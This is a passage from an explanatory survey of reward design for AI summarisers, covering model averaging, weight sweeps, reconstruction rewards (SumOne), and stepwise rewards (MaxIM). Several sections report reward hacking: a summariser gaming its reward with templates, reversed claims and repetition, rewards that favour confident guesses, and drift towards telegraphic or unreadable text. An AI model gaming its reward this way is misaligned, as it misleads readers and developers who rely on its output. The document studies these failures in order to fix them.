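It is surprising that averaging the parameters works, since a network's output is not a linear function of them. The main condition is that both models start from the same pre-trained model, which rules out networks trained separately from scratch. Training then makes fairly small changes to each model, and when the changes are small, averaging the parameters has roughly the same effect as averaging the outputs. Rame and colleagues check that the averaged model scores at least as well on each reward as the weighted average of the two models' scores.

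For summaries, they trained LLaMA-7B, an older open model from Meta, using PPO. One reward came from a model trained on human comparisons in the style of Stiennon and colleagues, which they describe as focusing on completeness, and the other came from a faithfulness classifier. They compared the averaged models with models trained on different weighted sums of the two rewards, measuring the area between each front and an ideal point, so smaller is better. On Reuters news, the area was 0.367 for the averaged models and 0.340 for the weighted sums. On Reddit posts, it was 1.176 for the averaged models and 1.186 for the weighted sums. Two training runs therefore came close to matching a series that took much more computation.

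Their summaries of a story about mob killings in Malawi show the effect of changing λ. At λ = 0.4, the summary says that vigilante mobs killed nine people and that the UN and the US embassy declared parts of the country no-go zones. At λ = 1, with only the faithfulness reward, it reads "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death." Roit and colleagues saw the same loss of detail with their entailment reward. Accuracy did not improve steadily, though. At 0.7, the mobs have "arrested suspected vampires", while at 0.9 the authorities are arresting suspected mob members, so one of the two is probably a mistake.

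Averaging works less well when the rewards conflict strongly, because the two models then move further apart. Rame and colleagues acknowledge this and saw it in image generation, where adding a reward that conflicted with image quality made the results worse. They prove that, for quadratic rewards, averaging loses nothing if both rewards have the same curvature, and that the possible loss grows as the curvatures diverge. Doubling the length of training did no visible harm on the news summaries.

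### Sweeping the weights

Averaging did much worse in a later experiment on Reddit summaries. Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026), in *SURF*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with PPO on weighted sums of a quality reward and a faithfulness reward, using six sets of weights. The areas listed below measure the region each front covers, so larger is better here. The last column gives the largest distance between neighbouring outcomes divided by the smallest.

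| Method | Area covered | Largest gap / smallest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged models | 0.75 | 161 |
| Evenly spaced weights | 3.76 | 5.9 |
| SURF | **4.03** | **2.9** |

With a ratio of 161, moving the dial would do almost nothing over part of its range and then change the summaries abruptly. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the small model and short training are the cause. Their model had about one-fourteenth as many parameters as LLaMA-7B, but nobody has varied model size alone. Developers should test the averaged models before offering users a dial.

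Evenly spaced weights also produced unevenly spaced summarisers, with one gap almost six times another. SURF corrects this by measuring the distances between outcomes and adjusting the weights. Suppose a developer tries weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the first two outcomes are 0.8 apart and the last two are 0.2 apart. The midpoint of the front is then 0.5 from the start, and straight-line interpolation puts it at a weight of about 0.31. SURF moves the middle weight part of the way from 0.5 towards 0.31, trains further and measures again.

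This gives people a more useful set of summarisers to choose from, but the summarisers themselves are not clearly better. The areas for SURF and for evenly spaced weights differ by less than their standard deviations across test batches. Both axes also show scores from the reward models used in training.

In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five weightings of quality against conciseness on Reddit summaries. They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B directly on pairs of existing summaries, using DPO rather than reinforcement learning. In each pair, the summary people preferred counted as better in quality and the shorter one as more concise. The two criteria conflicted in 60% of the 92,858 pairs, where people preferred the longer summary.

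The training method accounted for some of that loss, so the conflict is weaker than it looks. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, every method tested improved Llama's quality measure, but only the paper's own method also improved conciseness. It adds a correction to the weighted gradient that helps whichever goal is improving least, and it caps each goal's share of the correction at the weight the developer chose. Without the cap, the correction tended to favour the goal with the small weight, contrary to the developer's choice.

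These measures record how strongly the model prefers the winning summary in held-out pairs, not whether it writes better summaries. The researchers also scored newly written summaries for quality against faithfulness, and their method again had the best front, though the scores came from two judge models. Chen and colleagues prove that training with the correction can only settle at points where the plain weighted loss is also stationary, so in theory the correction should not reach any balance that the plain loss could not. The gain must then come from the path training takes, or from which of several such points it reaches.

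### Who chooses, and whether a bad score can be repaired

The methods put the choice in different hands:

| Method | What it needs | Who sets the balance |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Human-written references | The references' writers |
| SAW | The mean and spread of each score | A formula, and any priorities the developer adds |
| Averaged models | One trained model per reward, all from the same start | The user, after training |
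| Weight sweep | One trained model per balance | The user, from a fixed menu |

When the weights come from CNN/DailyMail's reference summaries, the people who wrote those bullet points set the weights without knowing it. With SAW, a developer can multiply each reward by a fixed priority without interfering with SAW's own weighting, because this multiplication doesn't change the reward's coefficient of variation. But the developer has to choose the priorities by hand, and SAW's weights keep changing how much those priorities count. Only the last two methods meet the objection of Hayes and colleagues that engineers decide trade-offs that the system's users should decide.

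None of these methods can reliably repair a faulty proxy. Inverse reinforcement learning comes closest in principle, because it lowers the weight on any score that the references do badly on. If a reward model favours long summaries and the references are short, the weight on that reward will fall. But the method would also lower the weight on an accurate faithfulness score if the references contained errors.

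SAW lowers the weight of a hacked reward only after the model has learned the hack. While only some summaries in a batch exploit the flaw in the reward, the scores vary widely, so SAW gives that reward more weight. The weight falls once nearly every summary exploits the flaw.

Averaging can dilute a fault that only one of the rewards has. In image captioning, Rame and colleagues found that averaged models often beat both parent models on scores that neither parent had been trained on, although all the scores compared captions with the same references. Users can also choose λ by looking at the summaries instead of the rewards. With eleven settings and 50 articles, raters would read 550 summaries, far fewer than the number people compared to train Stiennon and colleagues' reward model. But if both rewards miss the same error, such as a wrong job title that the classifier accepts, there may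 be no setting of λ that removes it.

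## Rewarding what can be recovered from the summary, with a price on length

A reward can test how much of the source a reader, usually another language model, can work out from the summary, instead of scoring each quality separately. A summary that leaves out the main event does badly, so relevance needs no separate score. Copying the whole source would do well, so the reward must also include a way to keep the summary short.

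### Filling in the blanks

Laban and colleagues trained an early summariser of this kind, *The Summary Loop*, without human-written summaries. Its main reward came from the blank-filling test described earlier, applied to the 15 most characteristic words of each news article. The model that filled the blanks could guess about a third of them without a summary, so the reward counted only the improvement on that figure.

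A list of keywords could score well on this test, because the blanks are never words such as "the". A second language model therefore scored each summary's fluency by how probable its wording was. The total reward was five times the blank-filling score plus the fluency score, and each summary had a fixed limit of 10, 24 or 46 words.

Three kinds of bad output still earned rewards. The summariser repeated phrases, broke off mid-sentence at the word limit, and sometimes wrote every summary to one template, "X talks with Y about the Z", with keywords from the article in the gaps. The template often produced false statements. Laban and colleagues subtracted 2 points for each of these faults. To detect templates, they checked whether any word appeared in the same position in more than half of the last 100 summaries. The finished 46-word summariser averaged about 2.6 points, so one penalty removed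 most of a typical reward. After training, each penalty applied to between 2% and 5% of summaries.

These summaries were slightly more informative than human-written ones by the blank-filling score (0.404 against 0.392), although they were shorter. However, one of the researchers checked 200 of them without knowing which system had written them, and found inaccurate statements in 24% and bad grammar in 18%. The figures for a pointer-generator network, which copied much longer passages, were 11% and 7%. One article reported that religious wedding services had fallen out of favour, but the summary said couples were opting for them. A reversed claim can be as useful for filling in the blanks as a true one, because it contains the same keywords.

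### Rebuilding an agent's history

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, hid whole passages instead of single words. Their summariser works for AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by searching the web, running programs and reading the results. An agent normally rereads the record of its earlier steps before each new one, which becomes expensive. SumOne replaces the older part of that record with a summary. Training works as follows:

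1. The summariser, which has 2 billion parameters, reads the old history and writes a summary.
2. A program divides the history into blocks of about 512 tokens and hides a random half of them.
3. A frozen model with 9 billion parameters reads the summary and the visible blocks, and writes what it expects the hidden blocks to contain.
4. A judge model compares each rebuilt block with the original. Recall is the share of the original content that the rebuilt block recovers, and precision is the share of the rebuilt content that the original supports.

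The quality score Q adds recall and precision and averages the result over the hidden blocks, so it runs from 0 to 2. The reward subtracts a price for length:

$$R = Q - \lambda\,\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}}$$

Here |S| is the length of the summary, $L_{\max}$ is the maximum length, and λ is the penalty for a summary of maximum length. Zhang and colleagues trained the summariser using GRPO with groups of eight and no KL penalty.

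### How the price works

Using another tenth of the length budget lowers the reward by 0.1λ, so the extra text raises the total reward only if Q rises by more than that. At λ = 0.1, the value that Zhang and colleagues chose, Q has to rise by more than 0.01. Because Q is an average, if the program has hidden 16 blocks, it is enough to raise the recall of a single block by more than 0.16. At λ = 0.5, that block's recall would have to rise by more than 0.8, which means recovering most of a hidden block.

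With this length penalty, the best summary length depends on the history. A long summary can earn enough reward to offset its penalty if the history is full of decisions and test results, but not if it is full of irrelevant web pages. Song and colleagues' compression-ratio reward instead favours the same ratio for every text. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* applies a fixed penalty to summaries that reach the length limit, so a summary just below the limit is penalised no more than a very short one.

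GRPO can make the size of λ irrelevant. If all eight summaries in a group have the same Q, the shortest gets the same high advantage at any positive λ. Similarly, keeping the weight on brevity small can have no effect when every answer in a group is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues tested four values of λ, and 0.1 gave the best results for web search and for questions about past conversations. At 0.01, the summaries grew longer without a matching gain. At 0.2 and 0.5, the summariser dropped useful information.

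### What the agents could still do

In the main tests, an agent did web research and repaired software using different forms of memory. The research score balances precision and recall, and the repair score is the share of problems solved. The reward for *CoMem*, another trained summariser, depends on whether the agent behaves as it would with the full history.

| Agent's memory | Web research | Cost per question | Software repair | Cost per problem |
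|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | **0.52** | $0.170 | **0.63** | $0.286 |
| Agent's own summaries | 0.44 | $0.044 | 0.56 | $0.082 |
| Untrained version of SumOne | 0.29 | **$0.031** | 0.51 | $0.073 |
| *CoMem* | 0.32 | $0.036 | 0.57 | **$0.065** |
| SumOne | 0.48 | $0.038 | 0.59 | $0.071 |

SumOne cut costs by about three-quarters and lowered each score by 0.04. Its advantage over the untrained version may come partly from writing longer summaries. In software repair, its summaries were 31% as long as the history they replaced, compared with 23% for the untrained version.

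To isolate the effect of the reward, Zhang and colleagues also trained the same model on a judge's direct rating of each summary, keeping the data, amount of training and length penalty the same. This version scored 0.41 for web research and 0.54 for software repair, below SumOne on both. A judge may rate a summary highly when it only seems complete, whereas reconstruction tests whether the information is there.

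On questions about past conversations, SumOne scored 0.47 overall and the model trained on direct ratings scored 0.36, both far below the 0.77 reached with the full history. But on questions about facts that had changed during the conversations, SumOne scored only 0.43 and the other model scored 0.71, possibly because SumOne's reconstruction reward gives as much credit for recovering an outdated fact as for recovering the current one. The reward treats every hidden block as equally important, although readers of a summary rarely find them so.

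A reward can instead favour the information the reader needs next. In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning*, a frozen reasoning model first continues its own work with the full text available. A summary then scores well if the same model, given only the summary and the last few lines of the text, still assigns high probabilities to those continuations. The plain form of this reward strongly favoured copying the end of the text, because the next words depend mostly on the words just before them. The researchers therefore gave more weight to continuation words that the end of the text did not predict well.

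The method was tested on lists of 64 unrelated multiplications. The reasoning model solved 46.9% of them when it kept all its earlier work, 72.9% with summaries from an untrained summariser and 82.2% with summaries from the trained one. When it kept only the last 256 tokens, it solved 74.0%. The trained summariser recorded which problems were finished 90.0% of the time, compared with 51.8% for the untrained one.

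### A summary that changes as the text arrives

In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) trained a summariser that reads a text in pieces. In the main test, it read scientific papers about 500 tokens at a time. After each piece, it wrote a new summary of at most 500 tokens using only the old summary and the new piece, so any fact it dropped was lost unless the paper repeated it.

At the end, a frozen model answered five multiple-choice questions about the paper from the final summary. It earned 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for declining to answer, and lost a third of a point for a wrong answer. The accuracy given below is the average score as a percentage. The option to decline matters because, without it, the model could use general knowledge to rule out implausible answers, and so answered 88% of questions correctly from an untrained summariser's 100-token summaries.

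A reward that arrives only after the last piece gives little information about which earlier update lost an important fact. Jeong and colleagues therefore added two rewards after every update. An additional model, the critic, supplies the probabilities q:

$$\text{sufficiency} = \log\frac{q(\text{answers} \mid \text{summary})}{q(\text{answers} \mid \text{no summary})}$$

$$\text{consistency} = \log\frac{q(\text{summary} \mid \text{old summary, new text})}{q(\text{summary} \mid \text{nothing})}$$

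Sufficiency measures how much the summary raises the probability of the target answers. Consistency measures how much better the critic predicts the new summary when given the old summary and the new text. The program averages both over tokens, limits them to a fixed range and gives them weights of 0.30 and 0.11. Added up over all later updates, they can raise or lower the total reward by at most about 0.2, while the task reward runs from 0 to 1.

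### Why sufficiency alone encourages guesses

Suppose an article about the library closure hints that opponents will sue, and that such hints prove right 80% of the time. If the summary doesn't mention a lawsuit, the critic gives each outcome a probability of 0.5. If the summary states as fact that opponents will sue, the critic gives that outcome 0.9. The average log-probability of the correct answer is then −0.54 with the statement and −0.69 without it. Sufficiency therefore rewards the statement, even though the article only hinted at it and it is false 20% of the time.

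Jeong and colleagues also argue more generally that the answers to five questions with five options each contain less than 12 bits of information, which takes up very little of a 500-token summary. The rest of the summary can contain plausible but invented claims without making the answers harder to predict.

Rebuilding the source from the summary would not reliably catch these inventions either because, as Jeong and colleagues point out, a false sentence placed next to true ones need not make the source harder to reconstruct. SumOne's precision score offers partial protection, but it falls only if the frozen model repeats the false statement in a hidden block. The consistency reward works in the opposite direction, from source to summary. An unsupported claim is no more probable with the source than without it, so it adds nothing to the reward or lowers it.

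### What each reward contributed

Jeong and colleagues also trained a summariser to keep notes on a simulated user's goals, mood and preferences during a chat. An assistant that could see only the most recent messages relied on these notes. GPT-4.1 then checked the claims in the final summaries and notes against the papers and chats:

| Rewards in use | Accuracy on papers | Contradicted claims, papers | Contradicted claims, chats |
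|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 54.44% | 0.65% | 7.04% |
| Task and sufficiency | 51.54% | **0.56%** | 6.48% |
| Sufficiency and consistency | 50.30% | 0.78% | 10.53% |
| All three | **66.39%** | 1.06% | **4.27%** |

Removing the consistency reward lowered accuracy on papers by 14.85 points, to 51.54%, and raised the share of contradicted claims in chats from 4.27% to 6.48%. The increase in chats fits the argument about guessing, since the summariser often has to infer a user's mood and goals. With all three rewards, summaries of papers had a higher share of contradicted claims, but they also contained more supported claims (54.0 against 49.9), and the answering model declined fewer questions (32.0% against 46.9%).

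The improvement in chats also looks smaller in absolute terms. The notes contained 22.0 supported claims without the consistency reward and 40.3 with all three rewards. By a rough calculation, contradicted claims per set of notes also rose slightly, from 1.6 to 1.9, although their share fell.

False notes lowered users' satisfaction, as rated by GPT-4.1. The rating was 8.58 out of 10 when the assistant had no notes. Notes from the summariser trained only on the task reward lowered it by 0.30, and notes from the one trained on all three rewards raised it by 0.05, which is too little to mean much. Yet the two summarisers scored similarly on the task reward itself, a grade for how accurately the notes described the user, at 8.79 and 9.00 out of 10. The task reward was a faulty proxy because it was given only at the end of the chat, when errors in earlier notes could already have misled the assistant.

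### When to withdraw the extra rewards

The critic's probabilities are only estimates, so Jeong and colleagues reduced the sufficiency and consistency rewards to zero during training and finished with the task reward alone. The timing affected accuracy on papers:

| Extra rewards fade over | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.10% |
| 13% to 60% of training | 61.18% |
| 45% to 60% of training | **66.39%** |
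| 65% to 90% of training | 61.12% |

Their explanation is that the extra rewards first help the summariser learn what to keep, but later push it towards the critic's errors. Every schedule beat training on the task reward alone (54.44%). The size of the benefit is less certain, because the published margins of error include variation between papers but not between training runs. On the 44 validation papers, the best schedule led the run without fading by only 2.73 points, or six of the 220 questions.

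MaxIM has a fixed length limit, but its results at four limits can be used to work out which length a linear penalty would favour. Accuracy was 34.26% at 100 tokens, 50.06% at 300, 66.39% at 500 and 67.04% at 800. Suppose a developer scores accuracy from 0 to 1 and subtracts a penalty proportional to length, equal to λ at 800 tokens. Going from 300 to 500 tokens raises accuracy by 0.163 and the penalty by 0.25λ, while going from 500 to 800 raises accuracy by 0.0065 and the penalty by 0.375λ. The 500-token summary therefore scores best of the four at any λ between about 0.02 and 0.64. A linear penalty needs little tuning when accuracy levels off this sharply.

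### Can people read these summaries?

A text can be useful to a language model but almost unreadable for a person. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, asked models to compress documents without keeping them readable. The compressed versions mixed several languages with symbols and emoji. University students answered fewer questions correctly from these versions than from the originals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro remained highly accurate. The comparison used only ten documents with three questions each, and the unreadable style came from instructions, not a reward.

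A length penalty could still push a summariser in that direction. In SumOne's reward, "the" is penalised as much as any other token but gives the frozen model almost no information. *Context Compression Is Not One Thing* (Bei, Arbuzov and colleagues, 2026) compared a clipped, symbolic style with a prose summary of the same length, using small language models as readers. The clipped style led to better answers on the hardest of three question sets. People can still read that style, but most expect a summary to be written in ordinary prose.

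MaxIM's consistency reward has a similar weakness, because the ratio also rises when the critic gives the wording a low probability without the source, as with a string of names and figures from the paper. Jeong and colleagues report that training without the task reward eventually drifted towards "telegraphic strings". On papers, the summaries from this training contained more supported claims than the full system's (63.4 against 54.0). But GPT-4.1 judged them more useful than an untrained summariser's only 47.0% of the time, compared with 72.9% for the full system.

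The reader model's biases also affect the style. *Scaling Up Efficient Small Language Models Serving and Deployment* (2025) describes a summariser of job advertisements that was trained using a job-search model, with a penalty for length. Its summaries stayed well formed, perhaps because the search model was trained on complete advertisements. But those advertisements were all in English, and the summariser tended to write in English even when the advertisement was in another language.

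SumOne's reward contains no score for fluency, and the instructions require only a brief that is "readable without the conversation". Some indirect evidence suggests that SumOne did not develop a private code with the model that rebuilt the hidden blocks. Four agents built on models from other developers all did better with SumOne's summaries than with their own. Compressed text does not always transfer this well between models. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, a DeepSeek model kept 96% of its usual accuracy on text that GPT-5.4 had compressed, but only 74% on text that Kimi had compressed. Even good transfer between models is little evidence that people can use the text, since people struggled with text that Gemini could use.

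If the only reader is an agent, none of this matters much, and recoverability is close to what the developer wants. If people will read the summaries, recoverability is only a proxy, and the writing needs a separate check. *The Summary Loop* used a fluency score. Wang and Lee (2018), in *Learning to Encode Text as Human-Readable Summaries using Generative Adversarial Networks*, had already trained a summariser whose output another network used to rebuild the source. They added a discriminator, a third network that pushed the summaries to resemble human-written sentences. People may still not understand a summary that resembles human writing, so the most direct check is to give them the summaries and ask them the questions that the models answered. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Jeong and colleagues report such a test.
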